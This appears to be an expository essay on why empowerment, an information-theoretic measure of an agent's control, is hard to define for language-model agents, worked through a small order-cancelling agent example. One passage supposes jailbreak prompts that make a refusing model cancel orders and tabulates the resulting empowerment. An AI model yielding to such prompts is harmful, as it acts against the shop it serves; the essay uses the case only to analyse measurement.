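# Why state-space empowerment is ill-defined for language-model agents

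## What empowerment and transfer entropy measure

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), with animals and simple robots in mind. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, later used it as a reward that requires no task. Language-model agents are programs that act by having a language model write text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes empowerment as a way to evaluate these agents without first designing goals for them.

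Empowerment can be calculated only after someone specifies which actions and outcomes to include, how the actions affect the outcomes, and how long after acting to measure them. In a simulated maze, these choices are mostly obvious. For an agent that writes messages and operates other people's software, all four are open, and the usual definition runs into trouble. That definition uses mutual information and channel capacity, two ideas from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication.

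### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B. Button A always turns a lamp red, and button B always turns it green. Someone in the next room can see the lamp but not the agent. If the agent presses each button half the time, the lamp's color gives the observer one bit of information about which button was pressed, because it answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

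Entropy puts a number on the watcher's uncertainty before looking:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Two equally likely buttons give an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent presses A nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because the watcher would usually guess right anyway. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one quantity when someone learns the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

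H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The two versions of the formula are always equal, so knowing the lamp's state reduces uncertainty about the button by as much as knowing the button's state reduces uncertainty about the lamp. The right-hand version is more useful for thinking about control because it starts with the variety of the outcomes and subtracts the part that the actions do not explain. If a lamp flickers between red and green at random, its color varies a lot, but none of that variety depends on the button, so the mutual information is zero.

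In the reliable setup, an agent that presses A nine times out of ten shares only 0.47 bits with the lamp, although the wiring has not changed. Mutual information therefore mixes two things together: how the world responds to actions, and how often the agent happens to choose each one. Channel capacity separates them. A channel, in Shannon's sense, is a table that gives the probability of every output for every input, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs can produce:

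C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

For the reliable lamp, the capacity is 1 bit whatever the agent's habits. Klyubin and colleagues also point out that capacity is directional, because it assumes that someone fully controls the input, while mutual information is symmetric and does not show what causes what. This difference matters for any measure of control.

Using the inputs equally often does not always give the maximum. Suppose button B becomes faulty and turns the lamp green only half the time, otherwise leaving it red. Pressing the buttons equally often now yields 0.311 bits. The maximum is 0.322 bits, reached by pressing the reliable button 60 per cent of the time and button B 40 per cent.

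The standard way to find the best mixture for larger tables is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) sets out its steps. The algorithm starts with all inputs equally likely. It scores each input by how much its outcomes differ from the average outcomes under the current mixture, raises the probability of inputs with high scores, rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. With the faulty lamp, the first round scores button A at 0.415 and button B at 0.208, and the share of A rises from 50 per cent to about 54. It settles at 60 per cent, where both buttons score 0.322 and changing the mixture further would gain nothing.

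### The 2005 definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv applied this to an agent by treating it as a sender whose messages travel through the world and arrive at its own sensors. Their model has three variables at each moment: the state of the sensor S, the state of the actuator A (whatever the agent acts with), and the rest of the system R, which includes the environment. The agent carries out n actions in a row and then takes a sensor reading. Its n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the whole action sequence to that reading:

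E = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

The number n is the horizon. The maximum ranges over all probability distributions over complete action sequences, and the agent commits to a sequence in advance, without reading its sensors along the way. This simplification lets Salge and colleagues treat each sequence as one large action. An agent that changes course in response to what it observes requires a closed-loop version, for which they mention directed information, a sum over time of the information that past actions provide about each new observation.

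The number of actions available to an agent sets an upper limit on its empowerment, but the actual value depends on how well the agent can tell their outcomes apart. An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if it can't distinguish their outcomes. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has one bit. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions or stay put, with a sensor that reports its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, so the 3,125 possible five-step sequences end in only 61 cells. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, for one step and log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, for five.

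The grid is an example of a general result. When every action has exactly one outcome, H(S|A) is zero, so maximising the mutual information means maximising the entropy of the outcomes, H(S). This entropy is highest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. In a deterministic world, empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach, and computing it doesn't require the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.

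The measure had a biological purpose. Natural selection gives an animal very little feedback, and the most decisive piece of it is death. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggested that creatures might instead follow a utility function (a score for how good a situation is) that is local, requiring no knowledge of the whole world or of a long past, and universal, taking the same form for every species. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person, and empowerment was a candidate for what these have in common. Othello players already used a cruder version, counting the moves open to them. To test the idea, Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to design sensors for an agent that moved near a signal source, with empowerment as the fitness score. The evolved sensors tracked the agent's displacement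 from the source when it was close, but only its direction when it was farther away.

Because empowerment is a maximum over possible behaviours, it does not depend on what the agent actually does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A skilled controller and a hopeless one therefore have the same empowerment if they occupy the same body in the same place. Similarly, replacing the model in a language-model agent leaves empowerment in the 2005 sense unchanged if the tools and permitted messages stay the same. Song and colleagues want a measure that separates good agents from bad ones, so they estimate effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour.

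The definition also counts only the causal effects of actions. If an agent opens a window whenever the forecast is for a warm afternoon, its actions predict the afternoon's temperature very well but have no effect on it. Klyubin and colleagues exclude such cases by drawing the actions from a random source independent of everything else in the system, so that any later match between actions and readings must result from the actions' effects on the world. Salge and colleagues likewise state that learning the channel generally requires intervening on the actions, and that passive records are enough only where one can rule out a common cause.

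Transfer entropy measures how much one process's past improves prediction of another process's next value, beyond what the second process's own past provides. Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) for pairs of recorded signals such as heart rate and breathing. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that, despite its name, it is a form of mutual information. Unlike empowerment, it involves no maximisation, so it describes two processes as they ran rather than what an agent could bring about.

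### Sensors first, states later

The 2005 definition measures an agent's influence only as far as its own sensors, and Klyubin and colleagues chose to stop there deliberately. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page matters, but a different result if the feeling of the moving hand matters too. They saw that information theory alone cannot settle which result to use, so they used what the agent itself perceives. They were not concerned with how much control an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view." A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but that control does not count if the patient never perceives the firing.

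An agent's empowerment depends on what its sensors measure. When Klyubin and colleagues placed a pushable box on their grid and gave the agent a sensor for the box's position, five-step empowerment ranged from 5.93 bits far from the box to a maximum of 7.79 bits. When they removed that sensor, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box as before.

They also wrote that the final sensor reading in the definition could be replaced with any function of what is downstream of the actions, including the whole series of readings or the agent's memory.

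The state-space version puts the next state of the environment where the sensor reading used to be. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define the empowerment of a state x as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of actions to the successor state X′:

C(x) = max over p(a) of I(X′; A | x)

Informally, empowerment is the logarithm of the effective number of successor states the agent can induce, where "effective" accounts for outcomes that partly overlap because of noise. In one example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to pick up and deliver a passenger, and the environment has 500 states. Over three steps, the taxi's empowerment ranged from about 1.55 to 2.75 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or roughly 5 to 16 effective successor states. It rose near a waiting passenger, because picking someone up is one more way to change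 the state.

This version became common in reinforcement learning, where the standard description of a problem includes a state. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, measure the information between a sequence of actions and the final state reached. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the next state and describes empowerment as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the set of actions, independent of the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) still uses the older version, which ends the channel at the agent's observations, and *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*, a primer on such measures, ends it at a later sensor value.

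Authors rarely comment on the change from sensory observations to states. Song and colleagues are an exception. They remark that empowerment originally concerned sensory observations, and say that they formulate it over hidden states to capture the agent's "true influence". The word "state" can mislead here, because empowerment can depend on the state the world starts in or on the state at the end of the channel. Salge and colleagues compute a separate value for each starting state, which they call state-dependent empowerment, but their channel still ends at the sensors. Here, a definition counts as state-space only if its channel ends at a state.

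On a grid where the sensor reports the complete state, the two versions give the same number. They differ when the agent sees only part of what it affects. The state-space version then also counts consequences the agent doesn't see, such as the patient's neuron, which arguably makes it more relevant to someone worried about an agent's influence. But it also needs a list of the world's possible states, or at least a rule for telling one state from another. Whoever is doing the analysis has to supply that list, whereas a robot's sensors are part of its body. In the taxi example, Jung and colleagues could take the list from the rules of the game.

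### Language-model agents and a worked example

A language model takes in text, called its prompt or context, and produces a continuation. It works with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words represented as integers. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes six integers when followed by a space. The model can consider only a limited number of tokens at once, and it keeps nothing between calls. To sustain a conversation, the surrounding software, known as the harness, stores the exchange and feeds all of it back in each time.

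An agent also needs tools. A tool is an ordinary software function that the harness offers to the model. The prompt explains how to request it, for instance by writing a weather request with a city's name in a set format. When the model writes text in that format, the harness picks out the request, runs the function, and adds the result to the prompt as text. The model then continues, perhaps with another request. Many coding agents have a tool that runs arbitrary commands on a computer. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

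A language-model agent acts on the world only by writing text that the harness executes, and it learns about the world only from the text that comes back. Text therefore serves as both the actuator and the sensor in the 2005 definition. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, outside robotics, empowerment needs a clear interface between agent and world, "some kind of substitute for embodiment". Whether text is a good enough substitute depends on the environment that the tool calls act on. Song and colleagues formally describe an environment with an underlying state, an observation of that state, and a function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. An analyst can write all of this down for the Tower of Hanoi, one of their test cases, because four disks on three rods have only 81 permitted arrangements.

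The running example is a small invented agent with the same advantage. It manages ten orders in a shop's database, all of which start open with empty note fields. At each step, the agent writes a 50-token message from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The message may contain one tool call, which can look up an order, cancel it, or attach a 20-token note to it. The tools are deterministic, and a message without a valid call has no effect.

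Suppose that the only thing that counts as an outcome is the status of the orders, open or cancelled. After one message there are 11 possibilities. The agent may have cancelled one of the ten orders, or all ten may still be open. Look-ups, notes, malformed calls and idle chatter all fall into that last case, however many different messages they involve. Since the tools are deterministic, one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes:

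log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits

To reach this maximum, the agent would have to cancel each order with probability 1/11 and send a message that cancels nothing with probability 1/11. A sensible shop assistant would not do this. If the agent cancels an order in one step out of ten, choosing uniformly among the ten orders, the mutual information between its messages and the order statuses is 0.80 bits. If it only looks things up, the mutual information is zero. Its empowerment is 3.46 bits in both cases, because empowerment measures what the agent could do. Empowerment changes with the situation. After three cancellations, seven orders remain open, so the next message has eight possible outcomes and empowerment is exactly 3 bits. Once every order is cancelled, empowerment is zero, because the agent has no tool for reopening orders.

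The example also shows that sensor readings can differ when states do not. A look-up changes no order's status, so it adds nothing to the 3.46 bits. But it does change what the agent reads next, since looking up order 3 returns different text from looking up order 4. A calculation in the 2005 style, with the returned text as the sensor reading, would count those as different outcomes.

### What a specification must fix

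The figure of 3.46 bits depends on four choices, which together make up a specification.

| What must be fixed | The choice behind 3.46 bits |
|---|---|
| Actions | Any message of 50 tokens, with at most one tool call |
| Outcomes | Which of the ten orders are open and which are cancelled |
| Environment boundary | The ten orders, initially open, and the three tools, with nothing beyond them |
| Horizon | One message |

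Different choices can give very different values, even in simple worlds. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found one-step empowerment between 1 and 2.32 bits, depending on the cell, and ten-step empowerment between 4.50 and 6.41 bits. The measure can still be useful, just as a speed is useful when people state its reference frame and have some reason for choosing it. For a simulated robot, the body and the rules of the simulation determine the actions, sensors and environment, so the experimenter has little to choose except the horizon, but much less is determined in advance for a language-model agent.

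Critics who call empowerment "ill-defined" for language-model agents may be making any of three complaints, and resolving one often doesn't resolve another.

The value is called arbitrary because it depends on a choice that nothing about the agent or its world settles, even if the mathematics is correct. In the example of the box on the grid, the same physical situation gave 5.93 or 7.79 bits depending on what the sensor reported, and the agent's body determined which value applied. If an agent has no body to settle the choice, two careful analysts can publish different values for it without either making a mistake.

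Empowerment can also be well defined but uninformative. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a ten-by-ten maze with a horizon of 100 steps. It can get from any cell to any other, so its empowerment is the logarithm of 100 everywhere, and the measure no longer distinguishes a dead end from a crossroads. They then imagine an agent whose sensors record every action it has ever taken. Every sequence of actions now leads to a different reading, so empowerment depends only on the number of sequences. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing, all-powerful beings see no structure in the world. Jung and colleagues found a related problem in the state-space version. With continuous states and no noise, each action usually leads to a slightly different successor state, which pushes empowerment to its maximum everywhere. They added a little artificial noise to make the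 values informative again.

The remaining objection is that the value exists and matters, but nobody can obtain it. Mohamed and Rezende raise this objection for ordinary reinforcement learning. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in effect enumerates all states, which requires an amount of computation that grows exponentially, and it needs transition probabilities that are generally unknown. Mohamed and Rezende instead maximise a lower bound on the mutual information, which a neural network can learn from experience. Better estimators of this kind address intractability but not arbitrariness, because an excellent estimator will return a precise value for whichever specification it is given.

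The order-handling agent's empowerment of 3.46 bits is easy to compute, because there are only eleven outcomes to count, and it is not trivial, because it falls as orders close. But it could still be called arbitrary, because it depends on what counts as an outcome. A shop whose warehouse staff act on the notes would want to include the notes among the outcomes, and would get a different number.

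## What counts as an action when the agent writes text

The order-handling agent's figure of 3.46 bits assumes that a whole 50-token message is one action. But a language model writes one token at a time, the harness executes only a small part of what it writes, and a task can take dozens of messages. An analyst could reasonably count a token, a message, a tool call or the entire episode as one action.

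### Tokens, messages, tool calls and episodes

Reinforcement learning needs a list of actions too, and researchers who train language-model agents disagree about the unit. The older convention, which comes from training on single replies, treats each token as an action. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) object that this mixes two kinds of step. Within a reply, the next state is the current text plus one token, but between replies the environment adds a whole block of text. They argue that a network trained to predict future reward averages over the two and predicts badly, so they treat everything the model writes in one turn as a single action. *Stratagem* (2026) does the same for models that learn by playing games, partly because it is hard to divide a reward at the end of a game among thousands of tokens. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) and *Multiscale Policy Optimization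 for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) keep both levels, with token choices nested inside turns.

These researchers want a unit of action that trains well, but how well a unit trains doesn't indicate how much control an agent has. If the outcomes stay fixed, the choice of unit affects empowerment less than one might expect. The values below are not published results; they come from applying the definitions to the example agent, with order statuses as the outcomes.

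| Unit of action | Number of alternatives | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a message | 10⁵ | 0 bits |
| One message | 10²⁵⁰ | 3.46 bits |
| One parsed tool call | about 10¹⁰¹ | 3.46 bits |
| Episode of ten messages | 10²⁵⁰⁰ | 10 bits |

The first token of a message can't cancel an order by itself, so its one-token empowerment is zero. If the message is finished except for its last token, the order number in a cancellation call, then ten tokens each cancel a different order and every other token makes the call fail. These eleven outcomes give the last token an empowerment of 3.46 bits. Empowerment over all fifty tokens is also 3.46 bits, because the message is a sequence of those fifty tokens and nothing from outside interrupts it. Using messages instead of tokens as the unit therefore gives the same value if the horizon covers the same text.

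Ten messages can cancel any subset of the ten orders, which gives 1,024 possible outcomes, or 10 bits. An agent reads replies between messages, so over an episode it chooses a policy rather than a fixed script. With deterministic tools and a known starting point, policies and scripts can reach the same outcomes. If other staff were changing orders at the same time, an agent that checked before acting could reliably produce results that a script could not, and only closed-loop empowerment would count those results.

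*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) divides an agent's actions into all possible token sequences and all combinations of a tool with its arguments. Counting only the tool calls shrinks the example agent's action set from 10²⁵⁰ to about 10¹⁰¹, but nearly all of those are notes that differ only in wording. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction and adds that one action may itself be a sequence of simpler actions. Such combined actions can greatly increase one-message empowerment. If the shop adds a tool that cancels a whole list of orders, one message can reach all 1,024 outcomes, and one-message empowerment rises from 3.46 to 10 bits, although the agent could already reach all of those outcomes in ten messages. A difference in one-message empowerment between two agents may therefore partly reflect how their tools are packaged.

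The survey describes free text as output that does not directly alter anything outside the model. This is true of the order-handling agent, whose free text reaches no one. It is no longer true when a customer reads "your refund is on its way" and drops a complaint, provided the analyst counts the customer as part of the environment.

Someone also has to decide what a malformed call does. In the shop example it does nothing. In the training set-up of *Agent World Model* (2026), a call in the wrong format ends the run at once with a negative reward. If the example used this rule and counted a stopped agent as a separate outcome, there would be twelve outcomes and 3.58 bits. Other systems return an error message. When Song and colleagues tested agents on retail customer service, smaller models invented many different invalid calls, and the varied error messages raised the models' measured influence.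 *EnvRL* (2026) describes a common way to avoid these problems, in which the environment supplies a list of admissible commands and the agent picks one. The list makes the action set short and definite, but only because whoever wrote the environment has already decided what counts as an action.

### Whether reasoning is an action

Many agents write out their reasoning before they call a tool. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the output was reasoning and how much was the command that the environment extracts and executes. Before any reinforcement learning, commands made up between 2.6 per cent of tokens (in a game of crossing a frozen lake) and 15.3 per cent (in Sudoku). In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a reference model's uncertainty about command tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the final reward varied between attempts at the same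 puzzle, but its uncertainty about reasoning tokens showed no relation to that variation.

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) treat reasoning as a special kind of action. Their agent has an environment state and a separate thought state. At each step it takes either an ordinary action, which can change the environment and earn reward, or a thought action, which changes only the thought state. They prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. A thought action earns no reward and delays the next one, so a policy that thinks and then acts well always earns less than one that acts well immediately.

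Thinking helps only while the policy is still imperfect. In one illustration, an agent must walk right to reach a goal and has two thought states. It initially walks left in one and right in the other. After one round of policy improvement, it switches to the better thought state before walking. After ten rounds, it walks right without thinking.

A thought, like an idle message, leaves the orders unchanged, so it adds nothing to the agent's empowerment. But if the analyst counts thoughts as part of the outcome, each different thought produces a different outcome, and the agent gains empowerment just by thinking.

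The alternative is to treat reasoning as part of how the agent chooses its actions. Song and colleagues do this by including reasoning, along with the prompt and memories, among the things the policy depends on. When they removed the instruction to reason, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The maximum empowerment over all behaviours could not have changed, because the same moves were available with or without reasoning.

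The second treatment is better for measuring influence on the outside world, except when the reasoning has effects of its own. Reasoning should count among the actions if, for example, a monitoring program scans it and can halt the agent, or the harness saves it for a later episode.

### The objection from size

With 100,000 choices for each of 50 tokens, the example agent has (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ possible messages. Almost none of them call a tool. If a cancellation call takes five exact tokens, including the order number, fewer than one message in 10²² contains one. These counts alone don't make a measure defined over the set meaningless, nor do they mean that the few useful messages are too rare to affect it.

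Jung and colleagues answer the second worry with a small example. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is about 0.056 nats, because it nearly always ends up in the same state. The capacity is log 2, or 0.69 nats (one bit). The agent reaches it by taking the last action half the time and dividing the other half among the remaining 99 in any proportion.

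The reason is visible when one writes mutual information as a sum over actions:

I(A;X′) = Σ p(a) · D(a)

Here D(a) is the score that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gives to action a. Two actions with identical effects have the same D, so merging them and adding their probabilities leaves the sum unchanged. Duplicate actions therefore don't affect capacity, whether there are 99 or 10²⁵⁰ of them.

Uniform choice also does badly over longer sequences. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, an agent has two actions with two distinct outcomes, but many longer sequences end in a trap. As sequences grow from one step to five, the effective number of outcomes under uniform choice falls from 2 to 1.14, while the number under the best choice stays at 2. The gap is far wider for the order-handling agent. Uniformly random messages would share less than 10⁻²⁰ bits with the order statuses, against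 a capacity of 3.46 bits.

This assumes that the outcomes are already defined, since two messages are duplicates if they have the same effect on the outcomes. Work on training agents, including that of Li and colleagues and He and colleagues, often defines the state as the whole history of the interaction, including what the agent has written. *SeeUPO* (2026) instead uses the state of the environment when the unit is a full reply, and the text so far when it is a token. If an analyst took the history as the outcome, no two messages would be duplicates, so one-message empowerment would be log₂ 10²⁵⁰, or about 830 bits, with or without tools. The "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" would then return because of the choice of outcome, not the number of messages.

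Robots are in a worse position than language models as far as numbers go, because a motor can apply any force within a continuous range and so has infinitely many actions. Their empowerment is finite anyway. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, add noise to the sensors and give the actions a power budget, a cap on how strongly they can vary. With one motor and one sensed quantity, their formula reduces to

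C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/σ²)

where P is the power budget, σ² is the variance of the noise, and g is how strongly the motor moves what the sensor measures. If g²P is fifteen times the noise, the capacity is 2 bits, as if the robot had four cleanly separate outcomes. Removing either limit makes the capacity infinite, since the robot could then use ever finer or ever larger movements to produce distinguishable readings.

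The noise and the budget are also choices, though a real robot's hardware suggests values for them. Jung and colleagues interpret the noise they add to simulated systems as the limited resolution of an agent's actions or sensors. For text, a limit on length already keeps capacity finite, so neither noise nor a budget is necessary for this purpose.

A huge action set makes empowerment hard to compute, but this is not a flaw in the definition. The amount of computation the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs, as Jung and colleagues implement it, grows with the square of the number of action sequences. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) identified this kind of computational burden as the main obstacle to using empowerment on real robots, and replaced the brute-force calculation with approximations that handle continuous actions. For the order-handling agent, one can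 sort the messages into eleven groups by reading the tool descriptions. A tool that runs arbitrary programs makes the sorting, and therefore the computation, far harder, because somebody has to find out what each program does.

### What the maximum ranges over

Even when we know which strings are possible, we still have to decide which ones the agent should get credit for. Empowerment leaves out the agent's controller, so read literally, the maximum ranges over every string the harness would accept, regardless of what the model would write.

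The state-space version gives odd results when secrets are involved. Suppose each cancellation needs a three-token code. The correct code is among the 10²⁵⁰ messages, and the state-space version holds the exact state of the world fixed, including the code. The agent therefore scores 3.46 bits even if it has no way to learn the code. Averaging over all the codes the agent can't rule out gives practically zero instead. If the agent can look up the code before using it, the closed-loop version restores the 3.46 bits, but the agent needs one extra message.

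One might restrict the maximum to strings the model would plausibly write. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how narrow that range is with a branching factor, the effective number of choices per token:

B = exp(H/N)

H is the entropy of the model's output in nats, and N is the output's length in tokens. Training a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably typically reduced the branching factor B by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was trained this way, had a branching factor of 1.28 on science and mathematics questions. With that branching factor, a 50-token message has about 230,000 effective versions instead of 10²⁵⁰.

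An effective number of strings doesn't determine which strings are plausible, though, and it is hard to say where to set the cutoff. The sampling software in Yang and colleagues' experiments usually kept only the likeliest tokens, up to 90 per cent of the probability, which made any string containing a discarded token impossible. Raising the limit to 100 per cent makes nearly every string possible again, with the same model and the same tools. Setting a minimum probability per string doesn't help either, because even an ordinary message among 230,000 has a probability of only about four in a million.

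It makes more sense to set a minimum for the effect, as researchers do when they ask whether a model can solve a problem. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the model's probability of success is above a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as beyond a model's capability if the success rate is below about 0.023, roughly the highest rate compatible with 128 straight failures. A model with a success rate of 1 in 200 would meet a threshold of 0.001 but not one of 0.023. It would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

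The gap between what a model could write and what it would write is widest when the model is trained to refuse. Suppose the order-handling agent runs on a model that almost always declines to cancel orders. Once in 10,000 messages it cancels one anyway, and each order is equally likely to be the one cancelled. Jailbreakers have found prompts that reliably make it cancel any one of three cheap orders, but no others. Further training could remove the refusals. The tools are the same throughout, but one-message empowerment depends heavily on what the maximum is taken over.

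| What the maximum may range over | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Every 50-token message | 3.46 bits |
| Effects the model produces at least once per 1,000 messages | 0 bits |
| The model exactly as deployed | 0.0018 bits |
| The model under any prompt found so far | 2 bits |
| Any model obtainable by further training | 3.46 bits |

All these figures apply the definition correctly. The first row is relevant to a shop owner worried about a thief with the agent's login, because the thief need not use the model at all. If the owner wants to know what to expect on an ordinary day, the relevant figure is the one for the deployed model, where nothing is left to maximise and the result is effective empowerment. The last row is relevant to someone deciding whether to publish the model's weights.

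Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write this choice into the measure. Their empowerment takes a set of allowed agents, Λ, as an explicit argument alongside the environment e:

E(Λ, e) = max over λ in Λ of I(A → O)

The arrow stands for directed information from the agent's actions to its observations. If Λ contains every possible agent, the result is the most directed information that any agent could achieve through that interface. If Λ contains a single agent, the result describes that agent alone. Restricting memory, computing power or permitted actions makes Λ smaller, which can never raise the maximum. Abel and colleagues trace the contrast to Capdepuy, who in 2011 distinguished the potential flow of information from the actual flow under one policy. Their channel ends at observations, but the state-space version can also take a set of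 agents as an argument.

The result depends on which agents Λ includes. Directed information counts only the variation in an agent's actions that its earlier observations leave open. A model that always gives the same reply to the same text has no such variation, so on its own it scores zero, however much it can do with its tools. For example, suppose ten prompts each make such a model cancel a different order, and an eleventh makes it cancel nothing. Each prompted model scores zero, so the maximum over the eleven is also zero. The value rises to 3.46 bits only if Λ also includes the agent that picks one of the prompts at random. The 2 bits in the table likewise assume that someone may choose among the prompts at random.

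An explicit Λ makes two published values comparable, but it doesn't determine which set is right, so the choice can still be called arbitrary. Sets that depend on prompting are also hard to estimate, because nobody can try every prompt. If someone later finds a prompt that unlocks a fourth order, the value rises from 2 bits to 2.32.

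## What counts as a state when there is no model of the world

Empowerment can be well-defined for an agent with a huge number of possible messages, as long as the outcomes are specified. A language-model agent has three obvious candidates for these outcomes. The transcript is all the text the agent has received and written. The agent's later observations are only the text that comes back to it from tools and people. The environment state is a description of the world outside the model that is sufficient to predict the effects of the agent's next action.

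### The three candidates in the example

The order-handling agent's figure of 3.46 bits is based only on order statuses, but the shop's database also contains the notes. A 20-token note can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, and the agent can attach it to any of ten orders, so an environment state that includes notes has about 10¹⁰¹ reachable values. The logarithm of that number is just over 335 bits.

Suppose the observations are brief tool replies. A look-up returns the order's record, a cancellation or a new note returns a short confirmation with the order's number, and a message without a valid call gets no reply. That makes 31 possible observations, or 4.95 bits. The transcript contains the message itself, so it gives the 830 bits already calculated for the full history.

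Now suppose every tool breaks, so that calls do nothing and return nothing. The figures below come from applying the definition to the example and are not published results.

| Outcome | Tools working | Tools broken |
|---|---|---|
| Order statuses | 3.46 bits | 0 bits |
| Order statuses and notes | 335 bits | 0 bits |
| Text returned by the tools | 4.95 bits | 0 bits |
| Transcript | 830 bits | 830 bits |

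Empowerment computed over the transcript is trivial because it is the same for an agent that can run the shop and an agent that can do nothing.

The 335 bits depend almost entirely on one tool, the one that writes notes. To reach that figure, the agent would have to use nearly every message to write a random note, and would cancel an order only about once in 10¹⁰⁰ messages. If notes can still be added to cancelled orders, closing all ten orders lowers the figure by far less than a trillionth of a bit, but it lowers the figure for statuses alone from 3.46 bits to zero. At this level of detail, empowerment mostly measures how long a note may be, and halving that length lowers it from 335 bits to 169.

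Leaving the notes out isn't obviously right either, because the warehouse staff act on them. Suppose some notes make the staff hold an order, send it by express or gift-wrap it, and the staff ignore all other notes. Merging notes with the same effect leaves 41 outcomes (one with no change, ten cancellations and thirty special treatments), or 5.36 bits. This may be the most sensible of the figures, but to calculate it an analyst must know how the staff would respond to every possible note.

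### Why the level of detail determines the value

A coarse-graining is a rule that treats many detailed outcomes as one. For example, it might ignore the notes or group them by what the staff do. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that coarse-graining cannot raise empowerment.

Let X′ be the detailed outcome and let Z be a coarser outcome computed from X′ alone. Once X′ is known, Z adds nothing further about the action A. Expanding the information that X′ and Z jointly carry about A in two different orders therefore gives

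I(A;Z) = I(A;X′) − I(A;X′|Z)

The last term is the information about the action that the merging discards, and it is never negative. The equation holds for every distribution over actions, including the one that maximizes the information Z carries about the action. Under that distribution, X′ carries at least as much information about the action as Z does, and another distribution may give X′ even more. The capacity for Z is therefore no larger than the capacity for X′.

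Adding detail to the state raises the value only if the agent's actions affect that detail. Adding the outdoor temperature to the order statuses changes nothing, because messages don't affect the weather. But computers record much of what people send them. If the shop's server logs every incoming message and the analyst counts the log as part of the environment, the state-space value is 830 bits, even when the order tools are broken. The analyst can then merge the outcomes into any number k of groups, from 1 to 10²⁵⁰, and obtain log₂ k bits. The choice of detail can therefore produce practically any value between 0 and 830 bits.

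The definition of an environment state requires only enough detail to predict the effects of the next action. This excludes some things, such as a log that no tool reads, but the required detail still depends on which effects the analyst wants to predict. The current order statuses are enough to predict order statuses after the next action, but predicting what the look-up tool will return also requires the notes.

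Physicists and engineers also use coarse descriptions. Temperature, for example, is meaningful even though it ignores individual molecules. They usually have a reason for the level they choose, such as laws that hold at that level. Jung and colleagues could base their choice on the rules of the taxi game. For an agent with general-purpose tools, the reason has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a list of goals or a learned text embedding, which in effect merges texts that it places close together.

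### The reply that empowerment never needed world states

The original definition of empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect its own sensors, so using it doesn't require listing the states of the world. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) keep this approach in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, though they mention in a footnote that empowerment can also be computed with respect to the objective state of the world.

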